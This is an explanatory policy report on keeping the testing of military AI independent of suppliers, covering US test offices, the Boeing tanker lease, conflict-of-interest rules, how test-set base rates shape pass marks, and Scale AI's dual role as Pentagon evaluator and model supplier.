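# Keeping the evaluation of military AI independent of the firms that build it

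## What it means for military AI to be tested independently

Independent testing of military AI means people with no stake in a sale measure how an AI system behaves and judge whether it does what the armed forces need. Armed forces buy much of their AI from private firms, which gain when their products test well and often know those products better than the testers do. The number of people who depend on the results is growing. In September 2026 a Pentagon official said more than 100,000 personnel were using one AI platform, the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

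*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three jobs that people confuse in ordinary speech. Testing produces data on how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation judges those data against a stated standard. The third job is deciding whether to field the system, meaning to give it to troops for real use. That decision also takes account of operational need, cost and schedule, and it usually belongs to an authority outside the test organization. A commander may therefore field a system that did badly, perhaps because the alternative is worse, without making the evaluation less independent. An evaluation is independent to the degree that nobody who gains from a particular result can influence the standard, the data, the judgment or what becomes public.

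The offices described below are American because the United States has the longest public record of such testing. Other armed forces may divide the work differently.

### From requirement to fielding

Suppose an army wants software that picks out vehicles in drone video. Its analysts now spend hours watching the video. The software would draw a box around each car or truck, and an analyst would review the boxes.

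The purchase begins with a requirement, the official statement of what the system must do. In this case, it might require that analysts be able to find vehicles by day and by night, over desert and over farmland. A pass mark turns the requirement into a measurable result, such as finding nine in ten vehicles with no more than one false alarm a minute. The service that needs the software sets the requirement, and testers advise on whether it can be measured at a reasonable cost.

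Next, a program office, the military office that manages the purchase, chooses a supplier and negotiates the contract. Its superiors judge it on delivering the system. The contract's terms determine much of what testers can see later, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). (The department, known as the Pentagon, has also gone by the name Department of War since September 2025.) When a supplier has trained the software on its own video, testers can be sure of access to that video only if the program office negotiated for it.

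Developmental testing runs alongside the design work to find faults while the supplier can still fix them cheaply. The supplier's engineers normally take part. If the software misses trucks under trees, they collect more footage of trucks under trees, retrain it and repeat the test.

Operational testing puts the system in the hands of ordinary troops in realistic conditions. The legal definition, in section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, refers to a field test for "use in combat by typical military users". For the drone software, that would mean tired analysts from a regular unit using a live feed over a poor link to look for drivers who are trying to hide. Each service has its own agency to run the tests, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. Under section 4171 of the same title, the supplier's employees may not help conduct the operational test of a major program,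 except in work that the supplier's staff will also do when the system is used in war.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sits above the service test agencies. It must approve the operational test plan of a major program before the test starts. Afterwards it reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. It oversees only a list of programs that are expensive, militarily important or of special interest to Congress or the Pentagon. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 173 systems of all kinds, including ships and missiles, at the end of September 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress, and its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* gives a figure of 378 reported uses of AI across the Pentagon by February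 2026. One system can contain several uses, so the two counts do not match up exactly, but many AI tools must fall outside the list. If the vehicle software is one of them, the service test agency can go ahead without DOT&E's approval of its plan.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) can be involved at several stages. It describes its mission as accelerating the adoption of data, analytics and AI. It also writes guidance on responsible use, and one of its divisions works to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. CDAO may therefore help assess the vehicle software while also wanting it adopted.

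The last step is the decision to field the system. For a major program, the Pentagon may not move past the first small production run until DOT&E has reported. It may field the system earlier, but DOT&E must then report as soon as practicable. Congress wrote the production rule with hardware in mind. A supplier can copy software at almost no cost, so a limit on production probably holds back a vehicle detector much less than a tank.

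### Capture without bribery

Evaluation is captured when it serves the interests of the firm being evaluated. Capture can result from corruption, but also from an ordinary working relationship.

Suppose the vehicle software is running late, and in developmental testing it misses many vehicles in snow. The program manager wants to deliver it, and so do the government testers, who have worked beside the supplier's engineers for a year and think the tool will help troops. The supplier's chief engineer says the snow footage came from a faulty camera and should not count. That may well be true, but the testers can't check because only the supplier has the relevant records. One tester, a computer vision specialist, also knows that this supplier is the most likely next employer for someone with her skills, and she does not press the point. The team drops the snow clips, and the score rises above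 the pass mark. Nobody has taken a bribe or lied, but the official who decides whether to field the software gets a report that overstates what it can do.

In section 4171, Congress barred any firm that helped develop or produce a system from taking part in setting the criteria for that system's operational test, whether or not anyone has shown bad faith. The rule is evidence that legislators feared capture, but it doesn't show how often capture happens.

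Pressure on evaluators can also come from inside the government, since a program office that wants to deliver its system has its own reasons to hope for a good score. Section 139 therefore makes DOT&E's director and staff independent of every Pentagon official responsible for acquisition, and lets the director take concerns straight to the Secretary without anyone's approval. It gives much less protection against political leaders. The President can remove the director but must tell Congress why. The Secretary can shrink the office, and GAO found significant cuts in its civilian posts after a May 2025 memorandum from the Secretary.

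Developmental testing and the CDAO have no comparable protection for their independence. In August 2025 the CDAO moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose organization also oversees developmental testing, so the official in charge of speeding up AI and the official who oversees early tests of it answer to the same superior. Oversight is also short-staffed. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026.

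### What AI changes

Most of this would also apply to testing a truck or a radio. AI makes independence harder to keep, mainly because testers depend more on the supplier and test results go out of date sooner.

Developers build modern vehicle detectors with machine learning, without writing out the rules the detectors follow. They show a detector a large number of labeled examples and let a program adjust the detector's internal numbers, of which there may be hundreds of millions, until its answers match the labels. A tester cannot tell from those numbers what the detector will do over unfamiliar ground, so understanding the system depends largely on knowing the training examples. The Department of Defense guidebook also warns that a small change in the input can change the output, and that good average performance does not guarantee tolerable worst cases. Improving the average can make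 the worst cases worse. For these reasons, and because suppliers change such systems quickly, testers cannot easily generalize from one test to the next situation.

The Pentagon met these difficulties early with Project Maven, which it set up in 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google worked with the project, according to eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images*. The team trained the software on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East, then took it to another location in the region, which had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training video, and animals that had not appeared in it. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the software was about 60 percent accurate a few days into the trial and about 80 percent accurate just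 over a week in, after the team had refined it six times in roughly eight days.

An independent evaluator would have had trouble testing the software that week. A test on the third day would have measured a version that was gone by the eighth, and the later score might not have held at the next location. The figures are also hard to interpret. The article's only quoted source on the trial is the general who oversaw the project, and a reader cannot tell whether the errors include vehicles the software missed or only those it labeled wrongly.

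Some suppliers may also host the model on their own computers, so that the military sends it data and gets answers back. Testers then have no copy of the model. The supplier could change it the day after the test, for good reasons or bad, and the testers might not find out unless the contract requires notice. The supplier can also see which inputs the testers are using.

The Pentagon has adapted its guidance to some of this with *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures specifically for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Newer systems are even harder to test with established methods. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents, programs that choose and carry out steps on their own, to scan military data and offer options to commanders. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions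 behind established methods, including that behavior is repeatable and that evidence stays current. They argue that agents weaken all eight, so a test can satisfy every procedure and still be a poor guide to behavior in the field. Their analysis excludes conventional machine learning, such as a vehicle detector, which evaluators can still learn a good deal about from a well-chosen sample of video.

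### The case for keeping suppliers close

Keeping the supplier at a distance has drawbacks, because its engineers know which conditions the software handles badly and their records of earlier versions can show testers where to look. The guidebook treats access to supplier data as purely beneficial, because a record of how the software performed during development may reduce further testing, while testing takes longer if the supplier withholds its data. DOT&E, the most independent of the Pentagon's test offices, wants to use data from suppliers' own tests and to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between supplier, developmental and operational testing. It expects to find faults earlier that way, when they are cheaper to fix.

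Delay also harms troops, who go without a tool while they wait for it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) puts the average time to deliver a first usable capability at about 12 years across 79 major US programs, up from 10 years across 82 programs in 2019. Project Maven delivered software to analysts in under eight months. They would have waited longer if an evaluator had insisted on a finished, unchanging version, and such software improves partly through quick rounds of use and correction.

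However, the 12-year figure is weak evidence against testing. GAO found that programs often start with optimistic assumptions about how their systems will perform in tests, and that schedules slip when the tests expose these existing errors. GAO criticizes late, reactive testing and recommends involving testers from the start and testing in repeated rounds.

That advice is hard to fault on engineering grounds, but it has testers and suppliers working closely together for years, and capture tends to grow under those conditions. Much depends on whether a supplier can share what it knows without gaining a say in the verdict. In principle it can, by handing over its training video, explaining the snow problem and suggesting further tests while someone else decides whether the snow clips count. The current American rules for major programs come close to this, since they let the supplier take part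 in developmental testing but not set the criteria for the operational test.

### Five questions about independence

Calling an evaluator "independent" conveys little, because it can be free of the supplier in one respect and tied to it in another. The answers to five questions describe its independence more precisely.

- Who wrote the standard? A firm that suggests the pass mark for vehicle detection can suggest one that its software already meets. The ban in section 4171 covers criteria for the operational test. It does not reach the requirement, which comes much earlier.
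- Who picks and pays the evaluator? The money for a major program's operational tests comes out of the program's own funds, so the cost of a thorough test competes with the cost of the system. DOT&E's power to reject a plan with too little funding is a partial check.
- Where do the evaluator's staff work next? A tester who expects to apply to the supplier for a job has a reason to be agreeable, whether or not anyone has made an offer.
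- Who controls access to the system and its data? Testers who see only what the supplier chooses to show them can do honest work and still miss the fault, as can testers who examine a version that the supplier has since replaced.
- Who can publish the results or stop the fielding? DOT&E must send Congress exactly the report that it sends the Secretary, who can add comments but not edit it. The production decision for a major program has to wait for that report. The report does not have to be favorable.

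## Writing the requirement and the pass mark

A test checks a system only against the requirement. If the requirement describes one firm's product, that product will probably pass, however independent the testers are. The best-documented American case involved refueling aircraft and came long before today's AI.

### The Boeing tanker lease

In January 2002 Congress authorized the Air Force to lease up to 100 Boeing 767 airliners, which Boeing would convert into tankers that refuel other aircraft in flight. The law named the product nine months before the Air Force issued its requirement.

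The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Boeing KC-767A Tanker Aircraft* (2004) traces the problem with that requirement to an instruction from a senior Air Force requirements official. He told his staff to match the requirement for the first 100 aircraft closely to a tanker that Boeing was already building for Italy, and to leave out anything that would delay delivery and add substantially to the cost. The resulting document contained details specific to the 767 until a joint review board made the Air Force remove them.

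The Air Force divided its needs into three stages and required the first 100 aircraft to meet only the first stage. The contract it negotiated did not include refueling several aircraft at once. It also left out the ability to exchange information with other systems, one of the seven characteristics the Air Force had classed as essential. The Italian design had a service life of 20 years, but the requirement was 40.

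The Navy had objected on one of these points. Government Executive's *Senator asks Pentagon watchdog to review tanker documents* (2004) describes a letter in which Senator John McCain wrote that the Navy's second-ranking officer approved the requirement in June 2002 on condition that the aircraft could refuel two planes at a time, and that the Air Force chief of staff then agreed to put off this capability until later tankers.

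The evidence about Boeing's own role is weaker. McCain (2004), in *Investigation Into Air Force Leasing of Boeing Aerial Refueling Tankers*, quoted an internal document in which Boeing planned to help establish a requirement that would lead to an affordable aircraft and "prevent an AOA from being conducted". An AOA, or analysis of alternatives, compares a proposed purchase with the other options. McCain also said that Boeing documents suggested the Air Force had let the firm modify the requirement during drafting. The quoted plan shows what Boeing wanted, but not which passages, if any, it wrote. Boeing may not have needed to write any, since the official in charge had already told his staff to follow Boeing's design.

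Accounts of the affair often center on Darleen Druyun, the Air Force official who negotiated the deal. She was sentenced to nine months in prison for negotiating with Boeing over the tankers while discussing a job there, which she later took. She admitted accepting too high a price as a "parting gift" to the company. Her admissions, as McCain recounted them, concern prices and contracts rather than the text of the requirement. After Congress had prohibited the lease, McCain and two other senators asked in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2004) how one person could have done so much damage unchecked. They complained that the Inspector General had looked for evidence of crimes without reviewing who was accountable for the management decisions.

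Testing would have come too late to correct the requirement. The Air Force planned to sign contracts for all 100 aircraft more than three years before the operational test. Two deputy directors at DOT&E objected in January 2004 that the law required testing before the Air Force committed to the bulk of the order.

The Air Force rejected most of the findings. It argued that no single aircraft can suit every refueling mission and that later stages would add what the first lacked. Boeing said it had produced a "totally compliant design", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Watchdog Questions Boeing Deal*. But compliance is weak evidence of quality when officials have fitted the requirement to the design. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tanker Blame Game* defended the officials, arguing that Congress had ordered them to lease 767s and that blaming them would discourage new ways of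 buying. The Inspector General read the law as permitting a lease of up to 100 aircraft, not requiring one.

Buying in stages is often sensible, especially for software. The problem here was that the Air Force had no plan to bring the first 100 aircraft up to the later standard. It intended to leave them without 12 of the 48 second-stage capabilities and all 17 third-stage ones.

### Firms that define the system they build

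Air Force officials at least wrote the tanker requirement. For Future Combat Systems, a plan to replace most of the Army's combat vehicles with new ones linked through one network, the Army hired Boeing to help define what it would buy. In 2003 it made Boeing the "lead systems integrator", the firm responsible for developing the whole system and fitting its parts together. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) assisted Boeing.

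The Army had practical reasons. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) describes a program with 14 major systems and an estimated 63 million lines of software, which the Army wanted in about five and a half years. It had too few people with software and network skills. Boeing and SAIC had 28 representatives on the team developing the network for every one representing the Army, and some of the Army's representatives were contractors.

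The Army wrote the operational requirements, then refined them with Boeing. It originally limited vehicles to 24 tons so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them. When a new type of armor proved less effective than hoped, the Army raised the limit to as much as 29 tons, which meant using the larger C-17. That may well have been the right decision, since a 24-ton vehicle could not protect its crew well enough. But GAO warned that more changes of this kind could keep development going while the Army got less for its money.

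Boeing's other roles made its influence over the requirement more worrying. It was developing two important pieces of the software. It also led the test organization jointly with the Army and recommended how many prototypes to build and what kind. Members of the Army's test community told GAO they were concerned about their ability to test independently while working so closely with the firm.

GAO did not call the arrangement improper. The Pentagon replied that the relationship was typical of major programs and that GAO had misdescribed how the Army set requirements. GAO clarified its wording but maintained that Boeing had a significant role in defining the requirements. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) reports that the defense secretary proposed restructuring the program that year to lower its risk. Boeing's role in the requirements can't explain all of the program's troubles, which had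 several causes, including technologies that were immature at the start.

The Coast Guard used the same model for Deepwater, its program to replace ships and aircraft. Deepwater's integrator was a joint venture between Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). Critics attacked both programs for running late and over budget. Supporters argued that programs this complex need an integrator and that having one can improve technical oversight.

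### The rules on conflicts of interest

American purchasing rules call this kind of problem an organizational conflict of interest, meaning a firm's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage. Lawyers usually sort these conflicts into three types, following a 1995 GAO decision on a military health care contract. The vehicle-detection software from the previous section can illustrate them.

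- Biased ground rules: a firm helps the army write the requirement for the software, then bids to supply it.
- Unequal access to information: a firm that manages the army's video archive studies footage that its rivals cannot see, and uses it to prepare a bid.
- Impaired objectivity: a firm judges software that it sells itself, or that a partner or competitor sells. Scale AI's contract to develop tests for the Pentagon, which also buys its AI, raises this question.

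The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing, has long required officials to look for such conflicts before awarding a contract and to avoid or reduce the significant ones. Under its traditional text, a firm that writes the complete specification for an existing product generally may not supply that product until at least the end of the first production contract. A 2009 law also generally barred firms that provide systems engineering advice on a major weapons program from helping to build the system.

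The traditional rules have large gaps. A firm that advises on a system's engineering is barred from supplying the system unless it has overall responsibility for developing it, a description that fits a lead systems integrator fairly well. A firm that did the development work can also help write the work statement for the next contract and then bid on it. Agency heads can waive the rules altogether.

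Some agreements, such as the flexible type called an "other transaction", also fall outside the regulation. The Army started Future Combat Systems under one of these. The parties wrote their own conflict-of-interest clause, which let Boeing compete for subcontracts if it took certain precautions, and a Boeing unit won one. After Congress objected to using such an agreement for so large a program, the Army moved to an ordinary contract. The new contract barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for any further subcontracts at any level, but by then Boeing already had the software work.

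Congress returned to the subject in December 2022 with the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act. The act gave regulators 18 months to update the definitions, add examples and write new disclosure clauses, but they did not publish a proposal until January 2025. Three months later the President ordered a rewrite of the entire Federal Acquisition Regulation to remove provisions that were neither required by statute nor otherwise necessary. Agencies then began applying rewritten parts through temporary deviations from the old text.

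The 2022 act remains law, so conflict rules have a statutory basis that much of the regulation lacks. But the act leaves most of the detail to regulators, including how long a firm that drafted a specification must stay out of the competition. For a particular purchase, the safest protection is a clause in the contract, like the one the Army eventually used with Boeing.

### Who writes requirements now

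The Pentagon has also changed who approves a requirement. Until 2025, a joint process let senior officers from all the services review major requirements before a program went ahead. In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered an end to that process, which critics had long complained was slow, and left the services to approve most of their own requirements.

The joint process was a weak check, as the tanker case illustrates. A joint board removed the references to the 767, and the process gave the Navy a chance to insist that the tanker refuel two aircraft at once, but the joint council still approved the requirement. McCain said the Air Force had falsely assured the council that the document was not tailored to a specific aircraft. Even so, a service that has already settled on a supplier now has one fewer outside reader to persuade.

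The growing preference for commercial products matters more for AI. An April 2025 executive order directed the Pentagon to look first to commercial products and to favor other transaction agreements, which fall outside the standard conflict-of-interest rules. When an army buys an existing product, the supplier has already decided what it does. Officials may start from the supplier's description and write a requirement to fit it, as the Air Force did, even if no one intends to favor the firm.

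Commercial buying has an advantage here if several firms sell similar products and other customers have already found their faults. That is true of general-purpose chatbots but much less true of software that finds vehicles in military drone video, whose only customers may be armed forces. The Air Force treated the Boeing tanker as a commercial item, although the Inspector General found that it had no commercial market.

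Speed can become a requirement too. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), the defense secretary told CDAO in a January 2026 memorandum to get the latest AI models to users within 30 days of public release, and to make this "a primary procurement criterion". This criterion favors firms that release new models often. It doesn't measure whether the newest model does a military job better than the last one, and 30 days leaves little time to find out.

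### How the test set decides the verdict

Even a well-meant requirement can make the test easy for a supplier through its choice of numbers. Suppose the drone software raises an alarm when it classifies an object in a video as a military vehicle. It finds 95 percent of the military vehicles and correctly clears 95 percent of everything else, such as tractors, buses and sheds. This sounds like a system that is right 95 percent of the time.

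Suppose the supplier proposes a test set of 10,000 objects, half of them targets. The software raises 4,750 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95 percent of its alarms are right. In the field, targets are much rarer. If only 100 of 10,000 objects are targets, the software finds 95 of them, but it also raises false alarms on 5 percent of the other 9,900 objects, or 495 of them. Only 16 percent of its 590 alarms are right.

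The software is identical in both cases. Only the share of targets, known as the base rate, has changed. The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where *d* is the share of targets that the software finds, *f* is the share of other objects that set off a false alarm, and *b* is the base rate. Here *d* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05.

| Targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
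|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |

A pass mark of "at least 90 percent of alarms must be right" would therefore pass the software on the first test set and fail it on the other three. A pass mark of "find at least 90 percent of targets" would pass it on all four, without counting false alarms. Overall accuracy, the share of all objects that the software labels correctly, is 95 percent in every row, but a useless program that never raised an alarm would score 99 percent on the last row.

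The right measure depends on the job. If analysts check every alarm, it may be acceptable for only 16 percent of alarms to be right. At ten seconds an object, checking 590 alarms takes a little over an hour and a half, while looking at all 10,000 objects takes nearly 28 hours, though analysts who check only the alarms would miss the five targets the software didn't flag. If a weapon used the same software and fired on every alarm without a person checking, it would attack 495 wrong objects and 95 right ones. For 95 percent of alarms to be right at this base rate, the software would have to correctly reject about 99.95 percent of non-targets.

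A half-and-half test set can be a legitimate way to measure how often software misses targets, because it requires far fewer objects than a realistic set, which would mean collecting and labeling 10,000 objects to include 100 targets. Testers can measure *d* and *f* on the balanced set, then use the formula to work out what would happen at the expected base rate. It is a mistake to write the balanced set's share of correct alarms into the requirement as if it applied in the field.

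The correction also depends on choosing realistic non-targets. If the supplier fills its test set with empty desert and parked family cars, the software may correctly rule out 99 percent of them but do far worse among farm trucks and construction machinery. The previous section's sample pass mark of no more than one false alarm a minute has the same weakness. A minute of desert video contains far fewer confusing objects than a minute over a busy town, so whoever picks the video can strongly influence the result.

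Existing guidance deals with only part of this. Courtney notes that the Pentagon's manual for testing AI requires government test data to be independent of the supplier's training data, so that software cannot pass because it was trained on the test data. But independent data can still contain the wrong mix of objects. Courtney also found that each service sets its own thresholds for sufficient evidence, including which sample sizes and statistical methods to accept, so the same result could satisfy one service and not another.

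### Keeping control of the requirement

Testers could spot many of these problems if they were present when officials wrote the requirement. For example, they would ask how common targets are in the field before anyone agreed to a figure. GAO looked closely at eight programs for its December 2025 report on weapons testing. Officials at nearly half of them had not asked testers for input while developing the acquisition strategy, the overall plan for buying and delivering the system. Eight programs are too few to represent the whole Pentagon, and an acquisition strategy is a separate document from the requirement. Still, testers who were left out of the strategy were probably also left out of early decisions about the requirement.

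The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to make programs obtain that input. A draft policy would go further by involving a test team in writing requirements and contracts. Navy testers told GAO that program managers have little incentive to involve them early, because many prefer to put off testing while they work on technical problems. Requiring their input would help. But in November 2025 the defense secretary ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, which may leave fewer testers free to take part.

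Officials can also tie the pass mark to the mission. For the drone software, they could start from how many alarms analysts can check in a shift and how many missed vehicles a commander can tolerate. They could then state the expected base rate and have the government choose test video to match several kinds of terrain. Several measures like these would be harder for a supplier to game than a single percentage. Some Pentagon officials want to move from fixed performance figures toward desired "system behaviors" that testers would check continually. This suits software that changes often, but a loosely described behavior gives a supplier more room to argue that its software has passed.

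Publishing a draft requirement lets rival firms, which have the knowledge and the motive, object to features that only one product has. But a rival has no reason to complain that a pass mark is too low if its own product benefits. Armed forces also cannot publish everything, since a detailed list of what a detector must find would help an enemy hide from it.

The strictest remedy is to bar a firm that drafted a requirement from bidding to meet it. This removes the clearest motive for bias, but it may also keep away the firms with the most useful knowledge. With few leading suppliers in the field, excluding even one could noticeably weaken the competition. Officials can reduce that risk by consulting several firms openly and banning only firms they pay to write the text.

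Many people in industry would say that all this asks too much of officials, who cannot specify technology they do not understand. Future Combat Systems supports this view, since the Army turned to Boeing partly because it lacked the skills to define a network itself. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms and found that they were drawn to flexible contracts that let them work out the solution with the customer, and put off by fixed requirements. An army that insists on detailed specifications may therefore lose good suppliers. But this is evidence of what firms prefer, and they would naturally want a say in the standard they must meet.

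The objection is strongest for specifications that tell a supplier how to build something. An official who prescribed the design of a vehicle detector would probably get it wrong, and the prescription would soon be out of date. But the army doesn't need to understand machine learning to know how many vehicles usually appear in a valley, or what happens when an analyst misses one, and it knows these things better than the supplier does.

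Officials need technical help to judge what is achievable. A supplier may be right that no current software can find 95 percent of vehicles under trees, just as the Army may have been right to accept a heavier vehicle. But the supplier may also be protecting a weak product. Testers can often settle the question by trying several firms' software on the same video before the army fixes the pass mark. If the army then lowers the mark, a written record of who proposed the change, and on what evidence, would let a later evaluator judge whether the reason was good.

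## Choosing and paying the evaluator

Once officials have written a requirement and a pass mark, the system can be tested against them by the supplier or by one of several kinds of organization with progressively weaker ties to the sale. Evaluators with weaker ties to the firm that built a system generally know less about it, so an army that wants independence has to give up some knowledge or find a way to replace it.

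| Evaluator | What it knows best | Who pays | What it risks by reporting a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Training data, earlier versions, known faults | The supplier, which may recover the cost in its price | The sale |
| Program office | The contract and the supplier's promises | The program's budget | Delay, and blame for it |
| Commercial testing firm | Test methods, and often rival products | Whoever hires it | Its next contract, and other business with the supplier |
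| Federally funded research center | Statistics, test design, past programs | Its government sponsor | The sponsor's goodwill |
| Service test agency | How troops would use the system | The service, while the program pays for the test | Friction with the service's leaders |
| DOT&E | Test plans and results across many programs | Its own line in the budget | Staff cuts, or the director's removal |

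### From the supplier to DOT&E

Every supplier has to test its own software to improve it, but the supplier also chooses the questions. In November 2024 Scale AI, a San Francisco firm that supplies labeled training data to AI developers, showed a reporter Defense Llama, its new military language model (a program that writes text in answer to a request). According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), the demonstration included a question about which munition would destroy a hardened building with the least harm to a civilian facility nearby. Defense Llama answered at length, while a commercial model shown beside it declined. When Defense Llama went on to describe Iran's tactics against coalition forces, a Scale executive vouched for the answer. The demonstration is good evidence that the model will answer military questions,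 but it does little to show that the answers are right.

A program office has a wider view because it knows what the supplier promised, and it can press for corrections. But it also gets blamed for delays, which gives the program manager an interest in a good score. If the office hires a testing firm to help with developmental tests, it picks the firm, sets the budget and decides whether to hire the firm again, so the firm comes to share some of that interest.

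Commercial testing firms often have skills that the government lacks, and one that tests many products can compare them. A testing firm's independence depends largely on its other customers. If it earns most of its money from AI developers, it stands to lose money by offending them, even when the government pays for the test.

Federally funded research centers have less of this problem. They are privately run organizations that work mainly for government sponsors and do not sell products, so they have no suppliers to please. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs such centers, provided analysts to DOT&E for many years but no longer does. A center still depends on its sponsor, though, and a sponsor that badly wants a system can press the center for a favorable evaluation.

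Service test agencies know how troops work, which a laboratory usually doesn't. They also have some authority, such as deciding how many copies of a system outside the major category the service must buy for operational testing. Their staff won't lose a contract by failing a system, but each agency belongs to the service that asked for the system.

DOT&E is the evaluator furthest removed from the sale. It mostly judges plans and data that the service test agencies produce, so its knowledge of a system is largely secondhand. The U.S. Code requires the President to list its proposed funding separately in the budget sent to Congress. Program managers therefore cannot cut its funding, and members of Congress can see when someone else does.

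### The legal bar on suppliers

Congress settled part of the choice of evaluator by law in 1989. The provision is now section 4171 of title 10, and was section 2399 until a renumbering took effect in 2022. Its three restrictions apply to different people.

The best-known rule bars a supplier's staff from taking part in a major program's initial operational test, except to do work they would also do in war. In a truck program, the exception lets the supplier's mechanics repair vehicles during the test. The exception could be much wider for AI. If the supplier hosts the model and its engineers will monitor and update it in wartime, the supplier has a good argument for letting them do the same during the test. This would be realistic, since troops would depend on those engineers, but the engineers could then adjust the system while testers were scoring it.

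DOT&E also may not hire a person or firm to advise on testing a system that the person or firm has helped develop, produce or test for a military department, a defense agency or another Pentagon contractor. The director can waive this rule in writing after taking steps to ensure impartiality, and the Pentagon's Inspector General reviews each waiver. The rule applies only to DOT&E, so a service test agency could hire the same adviser.

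The broadest restriction, described earlier, bars any firm that helped develop, produce or test the system from helping to set the criteria for its operational test, no matter who hires the firm. In 1992 Congress exempted firms whose only involvement was testing for the federal government. Without that exemption, a testing firm that had worked on an early trial could not help design a later one.

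All three restrictions depend on whether a firm has worked on the system itself, so they don't exclude a rival of the supplier or a testing firm that relies on the supplier's other products for its income. Only the general conflict-of-interest rules cover those cases.

### What the bar leaves out

The ban on supplier staff doesn't cover developmental testing, and extending it there would be a mistake, because engineers need to see their software fail. But DOT&E wants to draw more on data from early tests, and the more it does, the more its final verdict will rest on tests that the supplier helped to run.

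Under the U.S. Code, the ban on supplier staff applies to major programs that buy weapon systems. A chatbot that summarizes reports or a tool that drafts war plans is not obviously a weapon, even if a commander relies on it heavily. Many AI tools also cost too little to count as major programs.

When an agency buys finished software, or uses it as a service on the supplier's computers, there is no production run that a test could delay, and testers may see little of the software. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) sorts purchases by what testers can see and how often they can test. When the government builds a model itself, testers can see everything and test throughout. When an agency adapts an existing model, they can see the data used to adapt it and test from time to time. When it buys a finished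 model, they see only the model's answers and may get a single acceptance test. The paper's example is a small search drone with a language model inside that turns operators' text messages into commands. The agency can try out the drone before ordering many, but it knows nothing about the model or its training data.

Some critics think the Pentagon already relies too much on such purchases. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, a research group, looked at published evaluation results for four commercial models that the Pentagon was adopting. She argued that the models would probably not meet the standard defense thresholds for use in critical military settings.

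Congress widened the gap in December 2025, when it told the Pentagon to set up an alternative testing route. PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, a reprint of the current law, includes the text. The route covers new programs for software and some hardware, and any others the Secretary designates. These programs do not have to hold an initial operational test. The ban on supplier staff refers specifically to that test, so it no longer applies to these programs. The ban on setting criteria is not tied to the initial test in the same way and may still apply wherever a service runs an operational test.

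Supporters of the new route can point out that, in return, the government must own all the raw test data, and that DOT&E has unrestricted access to them and must assess them throughout the system's life. For software that changes every month, this may be more useful than one large test. However, the data may include results from the supplier's own tests, and the services need a process for independently validating those results only "if needed". DOT&E can criticize a weak test strategy but can't insist on a particular test plan or on approving tests in advance. The law gives the services the main responsibility for choosing evaluators but doesn't specify how independent of the supplier those evaluators must be.

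### Scale AI as tester and supplier

In February 2024 CDAO hired Scale AI for a year to help it work out how to test language models. They are harder to test than a vehicle detector, where the vehicle is either in the picture or not, because a question can have several acceptable answers and a small change of wording can alter the meaning. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* describes a plan to build sets of questions and answers with Pentagon insiders. Layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as one from a person in the military. These would be "holdout" sets, meaning data not used to train the models. Experts would test existing models on them and write a short card on each model's performance and best uses.

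Scale AI announced that it would build the resulting benchmarks, or standard tests, into its own testing platform, and that the measurements would help identify models ready for military use. CDAO kept some of its testing. Its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) sets out its own frameworks for testing models, the systems that contain them, their effect on users and their performance in realistic missions. But unlike most government testers, Scale knew the leading language models well.

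Scale AI knew the leading language models because their developers were its customers. Wang (2023), Scale's founder and then its chief executive, told a Senate forum that its data business served every leading language model, including those of OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Scale fine-tuned the models (trained them further on selected examples), attacked them to expose faults, or tested them. Scale was also already a supplier to the office that hired it as an evaluator, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In 2022 CDAO's predecessor had given Scale an agreement worth nearly $250 million to provide federal agencies with its technology (Demarest, 2024). The testing contract was announced without a price.

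Scale then became a larger supplier of military AI. It had adapted Defense Llama from Meta's Llama 3 during the year before the model's release, so the work overlapped with the testing contract. The Scale executive at the demonstration told DefenseScoop that the model came partly from the firm's test and evaluation work with military commands. In that work, Scale had found that commercial models refused many questions about warfare, and it trained its own model to refuse fewer.

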